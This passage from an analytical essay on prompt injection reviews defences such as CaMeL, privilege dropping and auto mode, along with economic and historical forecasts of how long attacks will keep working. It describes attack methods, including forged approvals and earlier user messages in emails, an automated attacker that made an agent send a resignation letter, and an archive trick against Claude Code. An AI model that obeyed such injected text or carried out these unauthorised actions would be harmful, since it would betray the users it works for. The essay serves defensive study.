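| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

For example, an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss can plan two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry could change the email's contents, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a second email.

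These designs limit the damage an injection can do, but they don't always prevent the injection. The recruiter in David C's example could have a separate model read each CV and return only a yes or no. The hidden line in the CV could still get its author an interview, but it couldn't affect the other candidates or make the system send out their details.

David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger search its files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search them either. The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an injection, but it is very restrictive for a general assistant. An agent comparing hotels on the open web would lose access to the user's calendar and credit card just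 when it needed them to make a booking.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. For an agent that writes software, one of the hardest of their ten worked examples, they found only the dual-model design suitable. Willison noted that a Google paper on agent security from about the same time describes telling trusted commands from untrusted data as a critical challenge, but does not go as far as the strict rule.

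### When the agent has to act on what it reads

A more basic objection is that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for general agents. Sahar Abdelnabi, who helped describe indirect prompt injection in 2023, and Eugene Bagdasarian argue this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is false, the email can cause an improper refund without giving the agent any orders. An agent that ignores all such claims is safe from false ones but can't process genuine refunds.

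They also give a proof, which considers two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker invented it. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both:

chance of paying the attacker = p

chance of refusing the genuine refund = 1 − p

The share of genuine refunds an agent refuses and the share of these attackers it pays always add up to 100 percent, so it can lower one only by raising the other. If it pays 90 percent of the time, it refuses 10 percent of genuine refunds and pays 90 percent of these attackers.

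The proof applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that whether they do depends on what the agent can check. If the department head signs approvals electronically, or the agent can ask her, the situations no longer look the same. An accounts clerk who phones a supplier to confirm new bank details is making the same kind of check. But attackers can make up any number of stories, and each kind of check covers only some of them.

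Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used false claims to attack an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked the assistant only to summarise messages, but its general instructions allowed it to send email when appropriate. An attacking model rewrote its own emails up to 15 times per run, with three separate runs per case. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7 percent of 150 cases, compared with 0.67 percent for unrefined emails. The most common trick was a forged earlier message from the user. The most effective emails also succeeded 63.3 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, unchanged.

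CaMeL would probably have stopped these attacks, since a program written to summarise messages would not need a step that sends one. The argument is stronger when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in the text. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. No one can write the program in advance, because the actions are in the list. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of such tasks, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for two groups of more precise requests.

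Three system designs other than CaMeL kept attack success to 11 percent or less even on these open-ended tasks. Two of them, Progent and DRIFT, often allowed only tools that read data. This blocks an attacker's payment, but it also blocks a genuine payment on the list. The third, ROPE, accepts a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace that detail to the user.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prompt injection. If the term covers only outside text that adds actions the user didn't ask for, CaMeL comes close to a root fix for tasks that someone can plan in advance. For those tasks, something close to a fix has been known for about 21 months, since CaMeL was published. If the term also covers lies that lead an agent to misuse an action it is supposed to take, the problem is closer to phishing, and separating instructions from data can't solve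 it. Parameterised queries have a similar limit, since a placeholder can't stand for a table name. A website can usually get around that limit with a fixed list of tables, but people want general agents precisely for tasks that nobody has listed.

### Are these designs in use?

Research on system designs has grown quickly. *PACE* (2026) lists at least eight systems related to CaMeL. One of them, RTBAS, asks the user to confirm an action when automatic checks can't establish that it is safe, and another, PACT, tracks where each input to a tool came from. Some of this work addresses practical problems with CaMeL, which checks its policies only when the program reaches each step, so a long job can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. For instance, a company may require approval before anyone disconnects one of its computers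 from the network. CaMeLoT rejects a program that leaves out this approval and sends the privileged model an explanation, which it can use to write a better version.

Some decisions still need a model's or a person's judgement. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) accepts this and argues that system designs are useful because they reduce those decisions to narrow, well-defined questions. It also calls for tests with longer tasks that change along the way, since current benchmarks may not show how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness.

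There is much less evidence of use in products. He et al. describe training on automatically discovered attacks as common practice in industry, but nobody seems to have published figures on how many products use CaMeL or a similar design. The 2026 papers on its successors report experiments rather than commercial use. Slow adoption would be understandable, because a company can put a detector in front of an existing agent without rebuilding it, while CaMeL requires a new way of running the agent, descriptions of every tool and policies that someone has to maintain. The resulting product would also complete fewer tasks, and few customers have so far lost money to prompt injection.

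## How long is prompt injection likely to stay exploitable?

The answer depends on whether prompt injection stops being exploitable only when no attack works on any system, or when attacks are no longer worthwhile against most deployed systems, even if a few still succeed. None of the older vulnerability classes has come close to disappearing entirely. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) points out that SQL injection still turns up 27 years after the first documented exploit.

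An attack pays when

success rate × value of a success > cost of an attempt

Suppose a hijacked agent is worth $700 to a criminal, about what brokers charge for access to an ordinary company account. At the 2.87 percent success rate from OpenAI's October test of GPT-6 Sol, the attacker earns about $20 per attempt on average. At GPT-6 Astra's 0.21 percent, the attacker earns $1.47. If each attempt is an email that costs one cent to send, the success rate has to fall below 1 in 70,000 before the attacker loses money.

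Better models alone are therefore unlikely to make attacks unprofitable while attempts stay this cheap. But an attacker also has to find an attack that works. Suppose finding one costs $50,000 in skilled work, and the supplier blocks it for every customer after 50 victims. Even if the attack never fails before then, the attacker earns only 50 × $700 = $35,000 and loses money. Developers can also reduce the value of a successful attack by limiting what the agent can access.

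Nobody has measured the share of deployed agents that are profitable to attack, but a review of 100 production agents in the second quarter of 2026 gives a rough upper limit. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document, and coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed. Attacks are presumably profitable on fewer than the other 89 percent, because an agent can fail such a test and still have nothing worth stealing.

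### What the older classes took

The table shows how many years passed between each class's first public description and three later events. Phishing has no precise starting date, so its figures start from 1996, when thieves were posing as staff of the internet provider AOL to get customers' passwords.

| Class | First described | Root fix | Fix becomes the default | Clear decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
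| Memory bugs | 1972 | 23 years for most applications (Java), 43 for kernels and browsers (Rust) | 47 years in Android, none yet for C and C++ projects in general | 50 years in Android, none yet at Microsoft or in Chrome |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 6 years earlier | 12 years or more | about 12 years for websites, none yet in CVE counts |
| Phishing | about 1996 | none yet, but 18 years for password theft (security keys) | none yet | none yet |
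| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2.5 years for tasks planned in advance (CaMeL), none yet for general agents | none yet | none yet |

Root fixes arrived anywhere from six years before a vulnerability class was first described to 43 years after, so an average would be meaningless. In the table, root fixes seem to achieve little until they become the default. SQL injection had one from the beginning, and websites still took about 12 years to become noticeably safer. Only Android has dates precise enough to measure how long bugs take to decline once the default starts to change. Google reported a decline in memory bugs about three years after the Android team began moving new development to safer languages.

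### Three scenarios

For a class that eventually gets a root fix, the total wait has three parts:

time to find the fix + time to make it the default + time to replace old systems

The stock and inflow model can turn assumptions about these parts into a date. The stock is exposed agents, meaning deployed agents that are worth attacking. Companies add to it when they deploy new exposed agents and reduce it when they retire, rebuild or update old ones. For simplicity, the scenarios assume that every agent is exposed at the start and that the total number of agents stays constant. Every parameter in the table is illustrative.

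| | Memory-safety path | SQL-injection path | Phishing path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to find a root fix | 10 | 0 | never found |
| Further years before new agents start to change | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Years for new agents to change over | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| New agents still exposed after that | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mean lifetime of a deployed agent (years) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Result: under half of agents exposed after | 22 years | 15 years | never |
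| Result: under a tenth exposed after | 27 years | 20 years | never |

Some of the numbers come from the records of older vulnerability classes. Android's move to safer languages began four years after the first stable version of Rust, and Google's simulation assumed a ten-year changeover. The ten-year delay on the SQL-injection path is the 12 years in the table of older classes minus the nearly two years since researchers published CaMeL. The rest are guesses. The ten years to find a fix on the memory-safety path are especially arbitrary, because finding one for memory safety itself took 43 years, and the same wait here would put the fix in 2065.

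If the changeover takes D years and an agent lasts L years on average, the exposed share t years into the changeover is

1 − t/D + (L/D) × (1 − e^(−t/L))

On the SQL-injection path, this leaves 49 percent of agents in use exposed at the end of the five-year changeover, even though nobody is deploying exposed agents by then.

The SQL-injection path fits only applications that can use a design like CaMeL. General agents have no root fix yet, so they are on one of the other two paths. On the phishing path, the outcome depends almost entirely on how good the mitigations get. If they leave 40 percent of new agents exposed instead of 60, fewer than half of all agents are exposed after about eight years, sooner than on either path with a root fix. Attacks could stop being worthwhile in most systems without a root fix, if mitigations keep improving and attackers don't catch up.

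### Why it could take longer

Prompt injection may never be fixed at its root in models that process instructions and outside text in the same way. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves that such a model can't guarantee that its decisions, such as whether to use a tool, depend only on the meaning of outside text. Encoding the same text differently may change the decision, even if the meaning stays the same.

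One step of the proof asks how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best possible detector would mislabel 1 percent of cases. Pant and colleagues argue that some overlap always remains because instructions and data share so many words.

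The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The two small models in the paper's experiment refused all five malicious requests. The proof also doesn't apply if ordinary software outside the model decides which tools it may use. Pant and colleagues nevertheless expect a long path like that of buffer overflows. By their count, it took about three decades to get from the 1972 warning to a mature set of defences, including stack canaries (1998) and processors that block data from running as code (2003). By the end of those three decades, attacks had become harder, but memory bugs still made up about 70 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities. The comparison is therefore more useful for estimating when attacks will stop being worth the effort than when they will stop working.

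Growing deployment gives attackers more targets. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that the share of organisations using agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) rose from just over 9 percent in early 2025 to almost 18 percent a year later. Agents can also do more. In a survey for *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, the investment firm Amplify Partners found that 89 percent of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52 percent the year before.

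If the number of agents doubles while the share exposed to prompt injection falls from 80 to 40 percent, attackers have as many targets as before. But once new agents are safe by default, growth makes the exposed share fall faster. A company that doubles its agents by adding safe ones halves its exposed share without replacing any old ones. Rapid growth is therefore most harmful if it comes before agents are safe by default, as it did when companies built websites on SQL databases.

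Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, thinks this is already happening. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, he says that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, and that defences designed for human operators can fail. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it contained every command the hijacked agent needed.

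Attackers can also rephrase an injection without limit, and small changes of style can greatly affect whether it works. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on injections written to resemble a model's own reasoning. Changing the style of these injections while keeping their meaning cut the average success rate from 61 to 10 percent. The researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise who is really speaking.

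Attackers can word an injection in unlimited ways, but few of those wordings may work. Willison also reports that Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to email his AI assistant and get it to reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against injection. About 2,000 people took part, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Anthropic's attacker did much better against the same model in the test of graphical computer use, so success evidently depends on the task and the attacker's skill as well as the model.

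Criminals may be acquiring that skill. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools to target AI agents. If many criminals could share a tool, they would divide the work of finding an attack, and that work is one of the few things that now make attacks difficult.

Recent results mostly show that more capable models are less vulnerable to prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tried injections from real web pages on models of different sizes. They worked in 4.2 percent of 1,200 trials on small models but in only 0.6 percent of 800 trials on closed-source models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own servers. Earlier results had made the opposite plausible. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a benchmark called BIPIA, in which more capable models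 were more vulnerable to hidden instructions, with a correlation of 0.64. A model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following hidden ones.

### How quickly can suppliers protect deployed agents?

The main reason to expect a shorter wait is that a few companies run most of the best models and can update them for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, and every Atlas user had it by the time the example was published. By comparison, the typical organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers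 were already exploiting.

Models have also become more robust within months. On the hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026). One kind of attack, which imitates the model's private reasoning, worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

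Suppliers can change defaults quickly too. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for its programming agent Claude Code, in which a second model checks each action before it runs. By mid-August, less than five months later, it was the default on most plans. PHP, in contrast, took more than eleven years to remove its unsafe database functions after introducing safer ones. Auto mode is only a mitigation. In Anthropic's tests, it would have missed 11 percent of dangerous actions, though human reviewers missed 86 percent.

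But many customers don't use the newest model. Datadog found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the data it examined for March 2026, 22 months after its release and after OpenAI had removed it from the ChatGPT website. OpenAI began using GPT-Red and its predecessors in training with GPT-5.3, so applications that stayed on GPT-4o didn't get that protection. Suppliers do eventually switch off old models, which forces customers to move, whereas nobody could force Java projects to stop using a vulnerable version of log4j-core.

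Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such limit. Nearly half of respondents to the Amplify Partners survey use them, almost always alongside closed models. A developer can publish a safer version, but each user has to install it, as with ordinary software.

Updating the model also leaves the application around it unchanged. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, where they could spread further. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but that no measure yet covers the whole class of attack. OpenAI offers a setting called Lockdown Mode that limits how a hijacked ChatGPT can send data out, but it makes ChatGPT less useful, and the company's security chief says it isn't meant for everyone. Suppliers can quickly turn on a protection that barely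 inconveniences users, but they may leave one that removes features optional for years.

No one seems to have published a figure for how long companies keep an agent in service, so the three-year lifetime in the scenarios is a guess. A shorter lifetime alone would make little difference. If suppliers replaced or updated agents after six months on average, the SQL-injection path would reach the halfway point after 13 years instead of 15, because most of the wait comes before the changeover. If they also cut the delay before the changeover from ten years to two, and the changeover itself from five years to one, the path would reach the halfway point after about three years.

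AI may shorten the wait in other ways. GPT-Red finds attacks faster than human testers, and AI could help write the tool descriptions and policies that designs like CaMeL need. There is good evidence that AI speeds up testing but little that it speeds up migration, and in ordinary software, AI already finds flaws faster than they are fixed. Attackers can also automate their work. In Williams (2026), *Unpacking Prompt Injection*, the analyst Kate Holterhoff describes an arms race in which both sides use language models.

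### Three survivors are a biased sample

Memory bugs, SQL injection and phishing are famous partly because they lasted. Suppose that there have been 200 vulnerability classes and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. The number that last more than 20 years is

200 × e^(−20/5) = 3.7

These three or four classes last 25 years on average. Anyone who studied only them would overestimate the typical lifetime by a factor of five.

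Some classes did fade quickly. Request forgery left OWASP's list ten years after web frameworks began to prevent it by default. Worms that spread through USB sticks are an even better example. Around 2008, Windows often ran a program on a USB stick as soon as someone plugged the stick in. Microsoft turned this off in a February 2011 update, and later reported that infections by these worms on Windows XP had more than halved within months. Microsoft alone controlled this default, just as a single supplier controls the defaults of a hosted AI model.

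Prompt injection isn't a random draw from all classes, though, because it has already lasted four years and general agents still have no root fix. That makes it more like the survivors than like the USB worms. The survivors' records also understate their full lifetimes, since none of the three classes has ended.

Industry guidance on prompt injection came sooner than it did for earlier threats. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* puts the delay before an industry standard or list at six years for SQL injection (really about five, since OWASP's first list dates from 2003), seven for mobile apps and about four for internet-connected devices. OWASP published its first list for language model applications, with prompt injection at the top, less than a year after Willison named the attack. Developers were therefore warned early, although publishing a warning is much easier than developing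 a fix.

### What its age alone predicts

A much simpler forecast needs no comparison with other classes. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, proposed estimating how long something will last from its age. If you see it at a random moment in its life, you are as likely to be in the first half as in the second. The chance that it will last at least Y times its present age is then

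1 / (1 + Y)

Gott's method gives prompt injection an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. It has been public since September 2022, or about 4.25 years, so the median forecast is that it will last another 4.25 years, until early 2031. The 95 percent range for its remaining life is 1/39 to 39 times its present age, or about six weeks to 166 years.

For SQL injection, the same rule would have given a median that was far too early. At the end of 2002, SQL injection had been public for four years, so the median end date would have been around 2006. It was still around in 2026, 24 years after the 2002 starting point. The rule would have given it a 1 / (1 + 6), or 14 percent, chance of lasting that long, so it allowed for this outcome, but the median was of little use for planning.

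Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the usual arguments for the rule are flawed. The statement about halves is true of a large collection of things seen at random moments, if you don't know their ages. Once you know how old a particular thing is, the forecast depends on what you already knew about how long such things last. Caves therefore recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

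His example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that, as of 1996, had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. If each of 30 teams had the same chance every year, their chance over nine seasons was 1 − (29/30)^9, or about 26 percent. They won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second calculation takes into account the number of teams competing, which is relevant and which Gott's rule leaves out.

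Gott's rule has the same weakness when applied to individual software flaws. In the data Alexopoulos and colleagues collected, a flaw's chance of disappearing didn't depend on its age. Under Gott's rule, a ten-year-old flaw would last a median of ten more years, but the measured half-life implies less than three.

Gott defended the rule in *Space Longevity* by applying it to the 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993. His 95 percent range was right for 94.55 percent of them. This is a good result for a mixed group, but the top of the range is more than 1,500 times the bottom, and success across a group doesn't make the rule reliable for one member. The philosopher Bradley Monton criticised the rule in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001), but added a note in 2005 saying he now found it reasonable when there is no other information.

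Suppliers release new models every few months, and agents probably stay in use for a few years. Neither fact shows when someone will find a root fix for prompt injection, so Gott's rule, which forecasts from age alone, may be a fair starting point for estimating that. The rule is a poor guide to how long companies will take to replace old agents, because it ignores both facts. It also gives the same forecast for the end of all attacks as for the end of profitable ones, because it uses the same age for both.

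### What others have predicted

In most published forecasts, some attacks will always work. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it expected to work on the problem for years. It aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, until people can trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. OpenAI therefore expects prompt injection to persist much as phishing has, but with mitigations that keep improving.

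The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because companies can train people to recognise scams but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for prompt injection. This is a fair point about responsibility. The comparison may also be too pessimistic as a forecast, because models have responded to training much better than employees did in the phishing trials.

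Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has become more pessimistic about prompt injection. According to Malwarebytes, the centre thought in 2023 that it might become the SQL injection of the future. By December 2025 the centre's David C thought it might be worse, and warned that a wave of breaches could follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. Williams goes further and calls it a permanent property of systems that reason over language. That may be true of the models, but attacks won't necessarily always be worthwhile for attackers.

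The research company Gartner (2026) expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection or weak access controls. This forecast doesn't separate the two, and it covers only their share of attacks, so it could come true whether successful attacks are rare or common. In another forecast, from April, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year. That would suggest continuing trouble, although not all of these incidents would be prompt injections.

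The clearest dissent comes from Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic then published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still work in up to about 4 percent of real scenarios. The test also covered only the attacks its designers chose.

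Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into downloading an archive and running code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. Willison later accepted that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the website. The attack therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's narrower claim, but it still compromised the user's computer.

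Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, named after the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA got used to ignoring warning signs. Rehberger had argued in an essay that AI companies were making the same mistake by treating the absence of a successful attack as proof of safety. In August, Willison wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. By early December, no known prompt injection attack had done damage on that scale.
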